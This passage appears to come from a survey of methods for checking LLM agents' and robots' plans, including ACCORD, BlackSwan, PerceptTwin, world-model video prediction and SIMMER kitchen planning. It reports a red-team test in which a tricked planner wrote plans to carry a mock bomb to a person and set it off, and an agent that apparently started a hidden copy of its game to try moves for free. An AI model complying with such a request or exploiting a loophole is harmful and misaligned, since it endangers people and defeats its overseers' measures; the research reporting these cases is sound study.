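VEGAS needs 96 model calls per step. They can run in parallel, so a step takes about eight seconds instead of three.

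### The tendency to approve

One plausible reason untrained verifiers add so little is agreement bias, the tendency of a model to approve the behaviour it is shown. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave models about 1,300 records of agents working on websites and desktop computers and asked whether each agent had completed its task. The models recognised most successes but missed many failures.

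Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two steps. The model first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would look like. It then reads the actual run and judges it against that description. If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, the description is likely to include sorting or comparing the prices. This makes the missing step easy to notice if the agent bought the first search result.

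| Model | Failures recognised | With the remedy | Successes recognised | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The remedy makes the models stricter, so they also reject a few more successful runs. GPT-5 was the most accurate and least biased of the models tested, and newer models may well be even less biased.

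Asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, raising the share of recognised failures on the website tasks from 47% to 48%. A majority vote improves a verdict only if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but when an agent had failed, a single answer was right about 48% of the time. Longer reasoning raised the share of recognised failures to 55%, but Andrade and colleagues found that the models often used their reasoning to justify a flawed run.

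A lenient checker can be worse than none. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to insert a hooked piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. The robot completed the task in 24% of attempts without a verifier, 16% with a plain verifier and 32% with the two-step version. The plain verifier got more attempts through the first half of the task but triggered too few new plans after that.

These models judged runs that had finished or were in progress. A checker that judges an action before execution has even less information, because it cannot observe the result. It can partly compensate by collecting evidence about the current state.

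### Collecting evidence before a change

ACCORD adds a second model that runs whenever the agent is about to change something. This model receives the instruction, the record of the run and the pending action. It searches the record for relevant facts, makes read-only probes for anything missing or ambiguous, and then approves or rejects the action.

The search through the record addresses the most common problem in the 30 failed ALFWorld runs from the first section. In 20 of them, the agent failed although the needed fact was already in the record. A script sorted the 30 runs by fixed rules, counting a fact as overlooked if, for example, the agent saw the right object but never picked it up, or picked it up but never heated it. The script would put an agent that found the object late and ran out of steps in the same group as one that forgot about it, so the agent may have actually ignored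 a fact in fewer than 20 runs.

In ALFWorld, ACCORD's second model writes a report before each action instead of giving a verdict. The report covers where the robot is, what it is carrying, where it last saw each object and which places it has not visited. It may contain only observed facts, so the model cannot add that potatoes are usually in the fridge. The agent reads the report and then chooses its action again. At the microwave, the report would show that the robot is carrying the potato. ReflAct provides similar information before the next action, but ACCORD can also check what the robot is carrying if the record might be out of date.

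In ACCORD's own tests, this raised the number of ALFWorld tasks GPT-5-mini solved from 77 to 85 out of 109, and its success rate on the harder split of AppWorld from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on that split rose from 73.4% to 84.2%.

It matters when an agent gathers evidence. On AppWorld's normal split, GPT-5-mini solved 63.7% of the tasks with plain ReAct and 61.9% when its instructions only told it to explore everything before starting. The full system, which looks for evidence after the agent proposes an action, solved 78.0%. Early exploration may miss facts that a later action needs, and the useful facts it does find can be many steps back by the time the agent needs them.

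Under ACCORD's instructions, the second model must approve an action if it cannot determine whether the action is correct.

### Collecting evidence against an action

A wrong action can pass every check that looks for supporting evidence. Oh and colleagues illustrate this with an AppWorld task in which an agent has to disable a user's alarms for work meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails and disabled two alarms. ACCORD's checker then searched the inbox for "cancel", found the same two cancellations and approved. Both searches missed an email from a third coworker, who had written "Cannot make it", so the alarm for that meeting stayed on.

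The paper's own system, BlackSwan, started with the same search and found the same two emails. It then looked for ways the list of alarms might be incomplete and generated the hypothesis that somebody had cancelled in different words. It searched for phrases such as "cannot make", found the third email and disabled all three alarms.

BlackSwan checks each action that would change something in three steps:

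1. **Expect.** The model states what this action should achieve, leaving out anything that later actions are supposed to do.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could go wrong. It may use the record of the run, but it cannot make any new probes yet.
3. **Test.** It examines every suspicion using the record and read-only probes, and then confirms, dismisses or defers it.

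An action can proceed despite deferred suspicions, but a single confirmed one stops it. The prompt gives the model five kinds of suspicion to look for: the wrong object, an incomplete set of objects, a wrong value or operation, a hidden state that changes the outcome, and a mismatch with the wording of the task.

Suppose the potato robot is standing at the microwave with the potato in its gripper and proposes to open the door. It expects the microwave to be open afterwards. Its suspicions might be:

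| Kind | Suspicion | How the robot tests it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | This is the oven, not the microwave | Camera image | Dismissed |
| Hidden state | The gripper is holding the potato and cannot pull the door | Record and gripper sensor | **Confirmed** |
| Hidden state | The door is stuck | Only pulling it would tell | Deferred |

The gripper is full, so the robot doesn't carry out the action and drafts another one, such as putting the potato on the counter. That action also changes the kitchen, so it goes through the same three steps. A suspicion that there is a plate in the microwave doesn't belong in this list, since a plate would not keep the door from opening. The robot should raise it when it is about to put the potato in.

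When the agent is about to declare the task finished, BlackSwan prompts for the part of the instruction that the agent has not carried out yet. This would probably catch a potato that is still cold, but it would be more likely to miss the open fridge, because the instruction doesn't mention the door.

BlackSwan allows at most three redrafts of a rejected action, and the third one runs even if the model has confirmed a suspicion against it. ACCORD also limits its rejections. Such limits keep an agent from getting stuck in an app, but they would be risky on a robot, which would often do better to stop and ask for help.

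### What the extra checking gains and costs

Oh and colleagues compared the systems on the 417 tasks in AppWorld's harder split, using Qwen3.5-27B. They wrote their own version of ACCORD because its code was not public. The table gives results with and without the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Costs are relative to ReAct with thinking.

| Agent | Solved with thinking | Cost | Solved without thinking | Cost |
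|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | 1.0× | 48.0% | 0.9× |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 2.7× | 55.0% | 2.4× |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 9.4× | 81.5% | 7.7× |

Each agent in this table had one worked example in its prompt. ACCORD did better with three examples, solving 71.9% with thinking, so a fairer estimate of BlackSwan's lead is about 13 points. On the 168 tasks of the normal split, BlackSwan solved 88.3% with thinking and ACCORD 79.4%.

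BlackSwan with thinking turned off did better than every other agent with thinking turned on, so the checks improved performance more than longer reasoning did. But at the token prices in the study, a task cost about 45 cents with BlackSwan, compared with 13 cents with ACCORD and 5 cents with ReAct. The comparison doesn't show how well ACCORD could do if as much were spent on its probes.

Of the two checkers, BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. A high rejection rate could mean that a checker objects indiscriminately. The action that ends the task is a better test, because it is the last chance to notice an omission. BlackSwan rejected this action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, so its objections at this point did not help to tell failures from successes.

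ACCORD also checked fewer places. In 53.1% of its failures, none of its probes reached the app where the mistake had occurred, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan. The most common error for every agent was leaving required changes undone. ACCORD missed 24.9 such changes per 100 tasks, and BlackSwan missed 16.1.

In AppWorld, such thorough probing takes only computation. To probe as thoroughly, a household robot might have to drive back to the fridge or open more cupboards, so it would need some limit on probes, such as the cost estimates described in the previous section.

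### Why the suspicions come first

BlackSwan differs from ACCORD mainly in that it looks for reasons against an action and writes them down before making any new probes. Oh and colleagues tested these two features separately on the harder split, with thinking off. In the "confirm" versions, the model listed what had to be true for the action to work. In the "unwritten" versions, it formed its questions while testing them.

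| | Written down first | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Refute | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Confirm | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how an action could be wrong, rather than asking for confirmation, gained only 0.1 points when the model did not write the questions down, but 5.6 points when it wrote them down first. Writing them down gained 3.4 points for confirmation and 8.9 for refutation, so the benefit seems to come mainly from combining refutation with written questions. These differences are somewhat uncertain, since BlackSwan's main result without thinking had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs.

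Oh and colleagues explain the effect by comparing it with preregistration in science, where researchers publish their hypotheses before they collect data. A model that raises and checks its doubts in a single step tends to raise those that look easy to settle. In the alarm example, it might check whether the two emails are cancellations, find that they are, and stop. Once the doubt about other wordings is on the list, the model has to return a verdict on it and cannot drop it or replace it with an easier one after the first probe.

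Self-grounded verification relies on the same principle as BlackSwan, but has the model describe good behaviour instead of possible mistakes. In both cases, the model commits to a standard before it receives the evidence it will judge. BlackSwan's separation is less strict, because the model has already read the record of the run when it lists its suspicions. If it misread an email earlier, the same misreading may keep it from suspecting anything.

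All four versions did much better than plain ReAct, which solved 48.0% without thinking and with one worked example. Much of BlackSwan's advantage over ReAct may therefore come from having a check at all, and less from whether the check looks for support or for refutation. Other parts of the system may also contribute, such as requiring the agent to read a function's documentation before using it and to match the words of the task to the available functions.

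### Weak models and ambiguous instructions

A checker can lower an agent's score if it rejects good actions or distracts the agent. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, this happened to ACCORD with some models. The table shows results on AppWorld's normal split:

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 14.9% | 41.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 61.3% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.9% | 82.1% | 91.1% |

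The loss with GLM-5.3-Flash is about three tasks in a single run, which could be chance. The loss with the small Qwen model is more serious, and ACCORD also fell below ReAct with that model on the harder split.

These results, however, come from a reconstruction, because the description of ACCORD did not specify several details, including the agent's basic prompt and the number of probes and rejections allowed. With three worked examples and Qwen3.5-27B, the reconstruction scored 71.9% on the harder split, against ACCORD's published 69.8%, and 77.2% on the normal split, against 81.5%. This is a reasonable match, but it does not prove that the original would also harm a small model. In ACCORD's own ALFWorld tests, the small Qwen3.5-9B improved from 36 to 44 solved tasks out of 109. The second model in those tests only reported facts and gave no verdicts, which may be easier for a weak model.

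Looking for refutation has a different weakness when an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose a house has two tables and the user says "put the potato on the table". The robot can flag that the user may have meant the other table, but it can't settle the question by probing the house. Oh and colleagues report that the same doubt may return with each new proposal and add to the work of checking.

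BlackSwan's prompt limits this by deferring any suspicion based only on a different reading of the task's wording. The action then goes ahead, and the robot may deliver the potato to the wrong table without asking. Oh and colleagues suggest using a recurring suspicion as a signal to ask the user, but they have not built this.

### Why the household results disagree

BlackSwan has large gains in AppWorld but very small ones in ALFWorld, where plain ReAct with Qwen3.5-27B already solved 98.8% of the tasks. The ALFWorld gain of 0.7 points is about one task in the standard set of 134, which is too small to show whether the method helps with household tasks.

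The probes were also more limited there. The agent could look around, check what it was carrying and examine things at its current location, but going to another place or opening a cupboard counted as a change. BlackSwan could therefore notice a full gripper but not look inside a closed fridge as part of a check. Every probe also used one of the 50 commands allowed per task.

The same model had a very different baseline in ACCORD's own tests, where plain ReAct solved 88 of 109 ALFWorld tasks (80.7%) and ACCORD solved 96 (88.1%). Both studies used tasks in rooms that do not appear in the training data, but ACCORD's tests used fewer than the standard 134 tasks. Oh and colleagues do not state how many they used, although their averages would fit three runs of 134.

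The missing tasks cannot explain the gap. If the 109 tasks are part of the standard set and ReAct had solved all of the other 25, it would still have scored only 84.3%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two studies set up the agent. Oh and colleagues turned thinking on, gave the agent two worked examples for each type of task, and described every command, stating, for instance, that the agent can carry only one object at a time. These aids could easily prevent many mistakes, but neither study tested how much each contributes, so the cause of the gap remains unclear.

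ACCORD's own ALFWorld score has a similar discrepancy. Oh and colleagues list it as 99.3%, which would correspond to 133 of 134 tasks, rather than the 88.1% from the 109-task test. They do not explain where the figure comes from, and it may belong to a different version of the experiment. We cannot tell from the ALFWorld scores which checker works better in a household until somebody runs both with the same prompt on the same tasks.

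## Checking plans in simulators and learned world models

BlackSwan, the checker by Oh and colleagues, defers any suspected problem that only the action can confirm or rule out, such as a stuck microwave door. A robot can resolve some of these suspicions earlier if its environment model is detailed enough to predict the action's effects. A symbolic rollout predicts only a short list of relations and states. More detailed models also predict distances, movements or the scene's appearance, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to write down as preconditions.

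### Three kinds of model

A 3D simulation contains a copy of the room, with objects of roughly the right size in the right places. A game engine or physics program moves a virtual robot through it. The simulation can show whether the microwave is on a shelf that the arm cannot reach, whereas the symbolic rollout for the potato plan checked only that the robot was near the microwave.

An agent can also write its own model as a program, using rules it infers from what it has observed of its surroundings. The program can include rules that the designers of a symbolic model may not know. For example, if a particular microwave keeps its door locked for five seconds after it stops, an agent that has seen this once can add the rule.

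A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what follows an action, in text or video. It can cover events that are hard to describe with rules, such as a potato rolling off a plate. But it learns what usually happens, so its prediction may be wrong in a particular case.

Li and colleagues compare the last two kinds for text. A program enforces its rules and gives reproducible answers, while a language model that predicts the next state in free text is more flexible but less consistent. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which trained language models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. At that accuracy, a rollout of the corrected potato plan's 22 actions would have about an 80% chance of being entirely correct, if the errors are independent.

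### From a scan to a revised plan

Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, build a 3D simulation automatically from a robot's scan of its surroundings and use it to correct plans:

1. The robot scans the scene, and existing mapping software turns the scan into a map. For each object, the map contains images, a written description and a point cloud, which is a set of measured points on the object's surface.
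2. PerceptTwin finds a similar 3D object in a database or generates one from the images. It then places the object where the point cloud is.
3. A language model reads the descriptions and decides which of the robot's skills apply to which object. The robot can slice a pepper, for example, and open a cooler.
4. A second language model, the planner, receives the task and a text description of the scene, and writes a plan.
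5. The simulation runs the plan and returns an error message if an action violates one of the hand-written preconditions.
6. A third language model, the judge, receives a list of everything that the plan changed. It returns one of three verdicts, "correct", "incorrect" or "unsafe", with a reason.
7. The planner revises the plan, up to five times.

Building the simulation for a scene with about 30 objects takes around five minutes with objects from the database and around an hour with generated ones. The database objects are good enough for the planner and the judge, which only read text. The generated objects look more like the real ones, which helps people who want to watch the plan.

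The judge catches errors that don't violate any precondition. In one run, it rejected a plan because the pepper ended up on top of the cooler instead of inside it. In another, it flagged a knife that was still within about 0.75 metres of a person. That distance comes from the 3D layout, and a scene graph with relations such as "near" and "holding" would not contain it.

Gauthier and colleagues tested three planners on five tasks, two about stacking blocks and three about preparing vegetables or putting them away. Each planner attempted every task five times.

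| Planner | Success of the first plan | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

Each planner had 25 attempts. GPT-5 succeeded in six with its first plan and in 22 after feedback. The hardest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in the cooler, takes at least 17 steps. GPT-5's first plan for this task failed in all five attempts, but four of the five succeeded after feedback.

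A sixth task tested whether the judge would stop a planner that a user had tricked. Gauthier and colleagues labelled a plastic toy as a bomb in the map and asked the robot to re-enact a film scene by carrying it to a laptop beside a person and setting it off. The planner wrote plans to do this, and the judge rejected them. Some plans were still unsafe after the last revision, but the judge flagged those too.

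The judge was sometimes wrong. In one block task, it rejected two plans because they did not put the tower inside a cardboard box, although the task did not require this.

These results are good evidence that feedback helps, but they don't show how much the 3D simulation contributed. Many of the first plans failed because they violated simple preconditions, such as holding the knife before slicing. A symbolic rollout would find these errors without any 3D objects, and Gauthier and colleagues did not compare PerceptTwin with one. They also scored the plans in the same simulation that had supplied the feedback, rather than on a robot. The simulation also has gaps. For example, when the robot slices a pepper, the text description changes but the 3D pepper stays whole.

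The simulation also helped people judge plans. Gauthier and colleagues showed 93 participants a video of either the scanned scene or the simulated run and asked whether the plan would succeed. For plans that failed because of a violated precondition or a similar fault, the simulation raised accuracy by up to 18%, unsurprisingly, since the video could include the error message. For plans that ran to the end but might have had the wrong result, the improvement was not statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked the mistake the potato robot makes. In one plan, for example, the robot picks up a mug and then opens the fridge, which is easy for a person with two hands.

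### Predicting whether a stack will hold

A plan can meet every precondition and still leave a cup balanced on the edge of a block. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo et al., 2025) uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to predict such results for a robot at a table. GPT-4o turns the camera image into a scene graph, then proposes a new arrangement of the objects and a sequence of movements to produce it. In a separate step, the verifier, it predicts the graph that would result from the movements and compares it with the proposed one. The verifier also judges whether the gripper can reach everything and whether the result would be stable.

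In an example from Lee and colleagues, the plan is to put a cup on a tray that already holds a block, then take the block off. The verifier rejects this because the cup would be unstable on the full tray, and suggests moving the block first. VeriGraph would probably have accepted the plan, because its rule concerns only what is on top of the object the robot moves, and nothing is on top of the cup.

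The verifier also receives the robot's recent movements and their actual results. If a similar stack has just collapsed, this is evidence against building another.

In these tests, Lee and colleagues had the robot explore without a set task, producing arrangements it had not seen before in order to collect varied training data. The entropy of the states it visited, a measure of their variety, was 4.1 to 7.8 times as high as with exploration methods based on reinforcement learning. Its scenes were 82% to 122% as varied as those human experts produced. These figures do not measure how often the verifier's predictions were right. The same model also makes both the proposal and the prediction, so a single mistake about how much fits on a tray could affect both.

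### Programs that an agent tests while using them

Once the robot has placed the cup, it can see whether the prediction was right. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses such comparisons to test the environment model every time the agent acts on it. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games with no physical equipment. It receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, so trial and error in the game lowers the score.

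A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, writes a Python program that predicts the screen after each action. Software then tests the program in three ways:

- The program has to reproduce all the observations recorded so far.
- For levels that the agent has already solved, the planning part of the program has to find a sequence of actions that completes the level inside the program.
- When the agent carries out a new plan, the software compares the predicted screen with the actual one after every action, and stops at the first difference.

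After a mismatch, the agent is supposed to correct the program before continuing. It also receives regular prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. Many programs can reproduce a few observations, and Rodionov expects a simpler one to be more useful for what comes next.

The potato robot might write such a program after opening the microwave ten times, always with an empty gripper. A rule that the door opens whenever the robot pulls it would fit all ten observations. When the robot then tries to open the door while holding the potato, the program predicts an open door, but the camera shows a closed one, so the robot stops. The ReAct agent carried on at this point. Comparing predictions with results stops the robot after one wrong action, but it cannot prevent that action, which may already break something.

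With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged a score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and averaged 41.29%. Results varied widely between games, and in one the GPT-5.5 agent took more than 1,500 actions without completing a level. Rodionov did not yet have access to the benchmark's private games, which would better test how well the method generalises.

Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. He suggests keeping several rival programs and choosing actions that could prove the current one wrong. He has not yet measured what each part of the system contributes, and his preliminary experiments suggest that simpler versions may do about as well.

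The games make exact comparison possible because the same action in the same state always produces the same screen. A kitchen camera never records the same image twice, so a robot would have to compare selected facts, such as whether the door is open. Merler and colleagues found in ViPlan that vision-language models are often wrong about such facts.

### Videos of grasps that never happened

Some learned world models take the current camera view and the robot's planned movements, and generate a video of what would follow. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models against real recordings of human hands and two kinds of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model generated a video from the first view and the exact movements in the recording, so an accurate model would reproduce what happened. In one example, the real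 gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit.

One of the scores, from 0 to 100, measures whether things are in the right place throughout the video. In the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found that all seven models scored higher for the arm than for the object in every setting. A likely reason is that the models receive the arm's movements as input but must predict what the object does.

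Another score measures whether each attempt ends in the right state. A vision-language model checks statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" against the predicted image. Cosmos 3 scored 53.1 over the first 30 seconds and 33.4 over the full recordings, which last about two minutes. The best model on this robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 and 60.3.

Even these scores may be too high. In one test, Duan and colleagues replaced the final image with an earlier one that contradicted the statement. The score fell by 67.9% on average, not to zero, so the vision-language model apparently still accepted some false statements. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with broader judgements, as no single vision-language model could reliably determine from a generated video whether a robot had completed its task. Combining several models did not help, because their biases did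 not cancel out.

In *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, O'Shei (2026) traces the false grasps to the training data. People usually record demonstrations to show a robot how to do something, so most recordings show success. In these recordings, when the gripper closes near an object, the object nearly always moves with it.

Suppose 95 of 100 recorded grasps succeed, and a failed grasp looks almost the same as a successful one until the arm lifts. A model that always predicts success is then right 95% of the time, so training does little to make it learn the small differences that distinguish the five failures.

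Including more failures in the training data should help, and Duan and colleagues included some. About 20% of the attempts in the recordings they used to adapt the models to the AgiBot robot fail or go poorly. In the test recordings, about 40% fail. The models still showed objects much less accurately than arms, so this share of failures was not enough to solve the problem. The main scores combine successful and failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how often a model shows a successful grasp when the robot missed. Some errors instead show a failure where the robot succeeded. In one recording, the robot closes all the drawers, but the generated video leaves one open.

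For a checker, a false success is worse than a false failure. If the video wrongly shows a successful grasp, the robot commits to a plan that will fail, whereas wrongly showing the robot dropping the potato only makes it spend some time on another plan.

In the example above, a model that always predicts success would be 95% accurate on its training data but useless as a checker. It detects none of the false assumptions, so d is 0 in the formula for the value of a check. It also raises no false alarms, so f is 0. The value of the check is therefore −c, the effort of running it, however large the loss it was supposed to prevent.

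A false grasp also affects the later steps of the rollout, which all start with the potato in the gripper, so the model may go on to predict a hot potato on the table. A robot that approves plans on grounded facts alone would not accept the predicted grasp as evidence, and would have to close the real gripper and look to see whether it held the potato.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

Better predictions would not be enough if agents used them poorly. The best model an agent could have is a copy of the environment. In an older version of Rodionov's setup, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up actions. Rodionov has since closed this loophole. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, deliberately gave agents a copy of the environment.

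They tested nine vision-language models on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding things in a simulated home, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agents either had no access to the simulator, could use it if they chose, or were told to simulate before acting. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Runs with at least one simulation when optional | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success when told to simulate |
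|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With the optional simulator, six of the nine models did worse, two improved by one or two percentage points and one stayed the same. Qian and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But no model showed the large improvement one might expect from perfect predictions.

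The clearest gains were in the two puzzles, where a wrong move can be impossible to undo. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Seven of the nine models did worse with the robot arm.

When using the simulator made performance worse, the agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. Some also misread the predictions. Runs with more simulations were less successful, although this may partly be because agents simulate more when a task is difficult.

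Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video model in place of the exact copy. GPT-5 never used the video model. Other models tended to form one guess and ask for a simulation to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, the video could make it look plausible. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them with what the agent observes, which is similar to BlackSwan's search for ways an action could be wrong.

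The test design explains part of the losses. Each run was limited to 15 turns, and a simulation used up a turn just like a real move. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate before acting, it spent an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns on simulations, and its success rate fell from 27% to 4%. The probes in EnvProbe also used up turns. On a robot, a few seconds of simulation would usually take less time than driving to the wrong room, so the turn limit may exaggerate the harm. The limit matters much less for GPT-4o with the optional simulator, which ran only 0.35 simulations per run, yet its success rate still fell by four points.

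Training may improve how agents use a simulator. Qian and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on 531 successful examples, some of which used the simulator. Its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 45% to 48%, but it did not improve on a set of image questions it had not trained on.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) reports better results for software tools. Its agents simulate tool calls before making them, which improved the share of calls that succeeded and the accuracy of their parameters in more than 20 tasks. However, a successful call can still be wrong for the task, so these measures reflect whether a plan can run more than whether it reaches the goal.

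PerceptTwin simulates every plan instead of letting the planner decide whether to simulate, and it returns a written error or verdict instead of images that the planner has to interpret. These differences may partly explain why GPT-5 gained 64 percentage points with PerceptTwin and only one point with the perfect simulator, although the tasks were also very different.

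## What a check misses when the environment model is incomplete

A plan passes the check if the checker finds no violation of the rules, given the objects and properties in the environment model. The check does not cover anything in the kitchen that the model omits. Most of the errors discussed so far were wrong entries, such as a record that puts the potato in the fridge when it is on the counter. When an entry is missing, the robot has nothing to compare with what it sees.

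Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, describe the problem with two models, the robot's own and the true one:

M = ⟨S, P, A, T⟩ and M\* = ⟨S\*, P\*, A, T\*⟩

In the robot's model, M, P is the set of properties and relations the model can express, S is the set of states it can describe with them, A is the set of actions, and T gives the state that follows each action. The true model, M\*, has the same actions but may have more objects, properties and effects. A rollout predicts each state with T, but the true transition function, T\*, determines what happens in the kitchen. The guarantees of symbolic planning therefore hold only when the model and the starting state are correct, as Qu points out. A sound checker approves only plans that succeed in M, but those plans may still fail in M\*.

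### Four gaps in a model of the kitchen

A model can be incomplete in at least four ways:

| What is missing | Example | What an approved plan can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| An object | A glass on the counter that the camera did not detect | The robot puts the potato down and knocks the glass over |
| A property | The potato's temperature | The robot hands somebody a scalding potato |
| A rule | A whole potato can burst in the microwave unless somebody pierces its skin | The potato bursts |
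| A tool | A way to smell the potato | The robot serves a rotten potato |

A second look at the counter might reveal the glass, but it does not help with a missing property, because the model has nowhere to store it. The graph that Wang and colleagues use can record a potato as cooked, washed or dried, but not as hot, heavy or contaminated with raw chicken juice. A missing rule can go unnoticed even when the model contains every relevant object and property, since the robot may have no reason to connect them.

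A check can also fail because the robot lacks a tool, even if the designer left nothing relevant out of the model. The model can include the property "rotten" and a rule against serving rotten food, but a robot with only a camera and a gripper cannot smell the potato. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which tests when robot planners decline an instruction, gives the question "Does the orange smell bad?" as an example of such a missing capability.

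### When a missing fact counts as false

Classical planning languages treat every unlisted fact as false, a rule that *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) calls the closed-world assumption. The assumption keeps reasoning simple, but its effect on safety depends on how a precondition is worded.

Under the closed-world assumption, a checker treats any fact missing from the environment model as false, which can lead it to approve a plan when something that must be absent is actually present. If a plan requires a potato in the fridge and the model has no entry for one, the checker rejects the plan. That may be a mistake, but a fairly harmless one. If the plan instead requires that there is no metal in the microwave, a missing entry makes the precondition true, and the checker approves the plan although nobody has looked inside.

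If missing facts count as unknown instead, both cases lead to a probe. But a robot can list a nearly endless number of things it has not ruled out, such as a fork in the microwave, so somebody has to decide which unknowns matter for the task. The third value, "unknown", also works only for facts that the model can express. If the model has no property for contamination, the robot cannot mark the potato's contamination as unknown.

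### The contaminated cutting board

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a kitchen model that covers some of what simpler models leave out. They collected recipes from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables, had GPT-5.4 extract the actions and objects, and corrected the results by hand. The kitchen model has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 sensible combinations, compared with about 594 in ALFWorld by the same count.

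A program runs each plan in this model. At every step, it checks the preconditions and records any violation as an immediate failure. It also tracks changes that don't block any step. For example, raw meat and unwashed vegetables contaminate any surface they touch, and the surface contaminates the next food that touches it. After the last step, the program searches the final state for latent failures, such as contaminated food that nobody cooked or a stove that is still on.

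The main example is a meal of chicken and salad:

| Step | Preconditions | Change that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | Met | Bacteria get onto the board |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken becomes safe, but the board does not |
| Slice the vegetables on the same board | Met | Bacteria get onto the vegetables |
| Serve the chicken and the salad | Met | Somebody eats the bacteria |

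A checker that tests only preconditions approves all four steps. Lu and colleagues call this failure irreversible because no later action can remove the bacteria from a salad. In a stew, cooking would solve the problem, so whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on the dish. Forgetting the salt in a soup is a latent failure that the cook can still correct.

Six language models wrote plans for 100 dishes, which take 26.6 actions each on average. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without any failure. GPT-5.4 produced 13, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 11, and the three open-weight models produced at most one each. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure. The usual cause was a property passing from one object to another through contact, as with the cutting board. Other plans skipped steps that recipes leave unstated, such as washing a dirty egg before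 cracking it, or left the oven on once the food was ready.

Immediate failures were even more common, and most resembled the potato robot's mistake at the microwave. For example, a plan would have the robot pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. Lu and colleagues ran these experiments in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, so current models may well do better.

### Feedback that covers only preconditions

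Lu and colleagues then compared several planning methods with GPT-5.4. ReAct and Inner Monologue received feedback from the kitchen program after every action. The other methods wrote the whole plan without feedback.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
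| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, because the program reported each one and the agent could correct it. But latent failures rose by 78%, and fewer plans were failure-free than with the plain prompt. The feedback covered only preconditions, so slicing vegetables on a dirty board looked like a success. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions during replanning also created more opportunities for latent failures.

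The paper's own method, counterfactual foresight, prompts the model before each action to work out the current state, check the preconditions, predict what the action will change and look for hazards. If the model finds a problem, it revises the action. In one breakfast task, GPT-5.4's plan without foresight had the robot handle raw bacon and then touch the bread with unwashed hands. The plan with foresight had the robot handle the bread first and added a step to switch off the stove.

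The comparison favours foresight because GPT-5.4 ran at a high reasoning setting with foresight and a low one with the plain prompt, and because the foresight prompt names typical hazards, including using the same cutting board for raw meat and vegetables.

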